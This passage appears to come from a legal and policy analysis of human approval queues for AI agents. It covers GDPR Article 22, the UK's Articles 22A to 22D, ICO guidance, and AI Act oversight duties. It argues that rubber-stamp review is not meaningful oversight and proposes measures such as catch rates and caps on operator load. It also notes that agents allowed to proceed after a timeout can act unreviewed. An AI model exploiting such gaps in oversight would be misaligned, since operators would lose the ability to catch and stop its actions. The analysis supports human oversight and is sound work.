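Data protection law treats a token approval much as Hsu and colleagues would. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article wouldn't cover the deployment, but it could cover an agent that decides on loans and sends each refusal to an operator for approval. If the operator's approval is a formality, the decision still counts as automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the review should be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU rules may change, because a second Omnibus, on data and cybersecurity, is still under negotiation. The law firm Freshfields (2026) expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

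On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more automated decisions in return for safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The UK regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. A lender whose operators approve refusals without reading them may therefore owe these safeguards to every applicant it turns down.

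Lawyers read "meaningful" in similar ways. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a person who reviews a decision and is free to alter it with one who rubber-stamps it. An article on recruitment from Chambers, a legal publisher, adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. That rules out an operator who opens the request after the agent has acted.

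The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and reported that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted that organisations were inconsistent in how they involved people.

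### Measurements that could serve as evidence

None of these texts prescribes the tests above, but a company could use the results to support its case:

| Legal requirement | Evidence from the queue | What the texts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight during use (Article 14) | Catch rate on test requests, by operator and time of day; reconciliation results | Which catch rate is high enough |
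| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Change in catch rate over a shift | Whether awareness is enough if the catch rate still falls |
| Ability to override or stop (Article 14) | Edits, refusals and timed drills | How quickly a person must be able to act |
| Competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Training records, account permissions, refusals that a manager reversed | How much training, and how many requests one person may handle |
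| Meaningful involvement (GDPR and UK law) | Decision time against length, changed outcomes, second reviews | How long or thorough a review must be |

A good catch rate on tests would be the strongest of these, because it measures whether people notice bad requests. Training records and permissions show only that people could have acted. Hsu and colleagues make a related criticism of the AI Act, which requires human oversight but provides no scale of autonomy or measure of how reliably a deployed agent works.

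Neither Article 14 nor the duty in Article 26 to assign competent people sets a number of operators, a limit on requests per operator or a maximum wait. Article 26 does require "the necessary support", which could arguably include enough colleagues. A regulator might well conclude that one operator with 500 requests a day can't provide effective oversight, but it would have to base that conclusion on general wording.

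Waiting time matters most to oversight when agents can act without an answer. If agents could proceed after five minutes, one operator at 90% utilisation could review at most 14% of their actions in time, however carefully the operator read each request. If agents had to wait for an answer, answers would still come late, but no action would go ahead without one.

Future technical standards may supply some of the missing numbers. Until then, a company has to choose its own and explain them. For example, it could cap utilisation at 80% and require 95% of decisions to arrive in time. It could also measure how long someone on duty at night takes to stop an agent.
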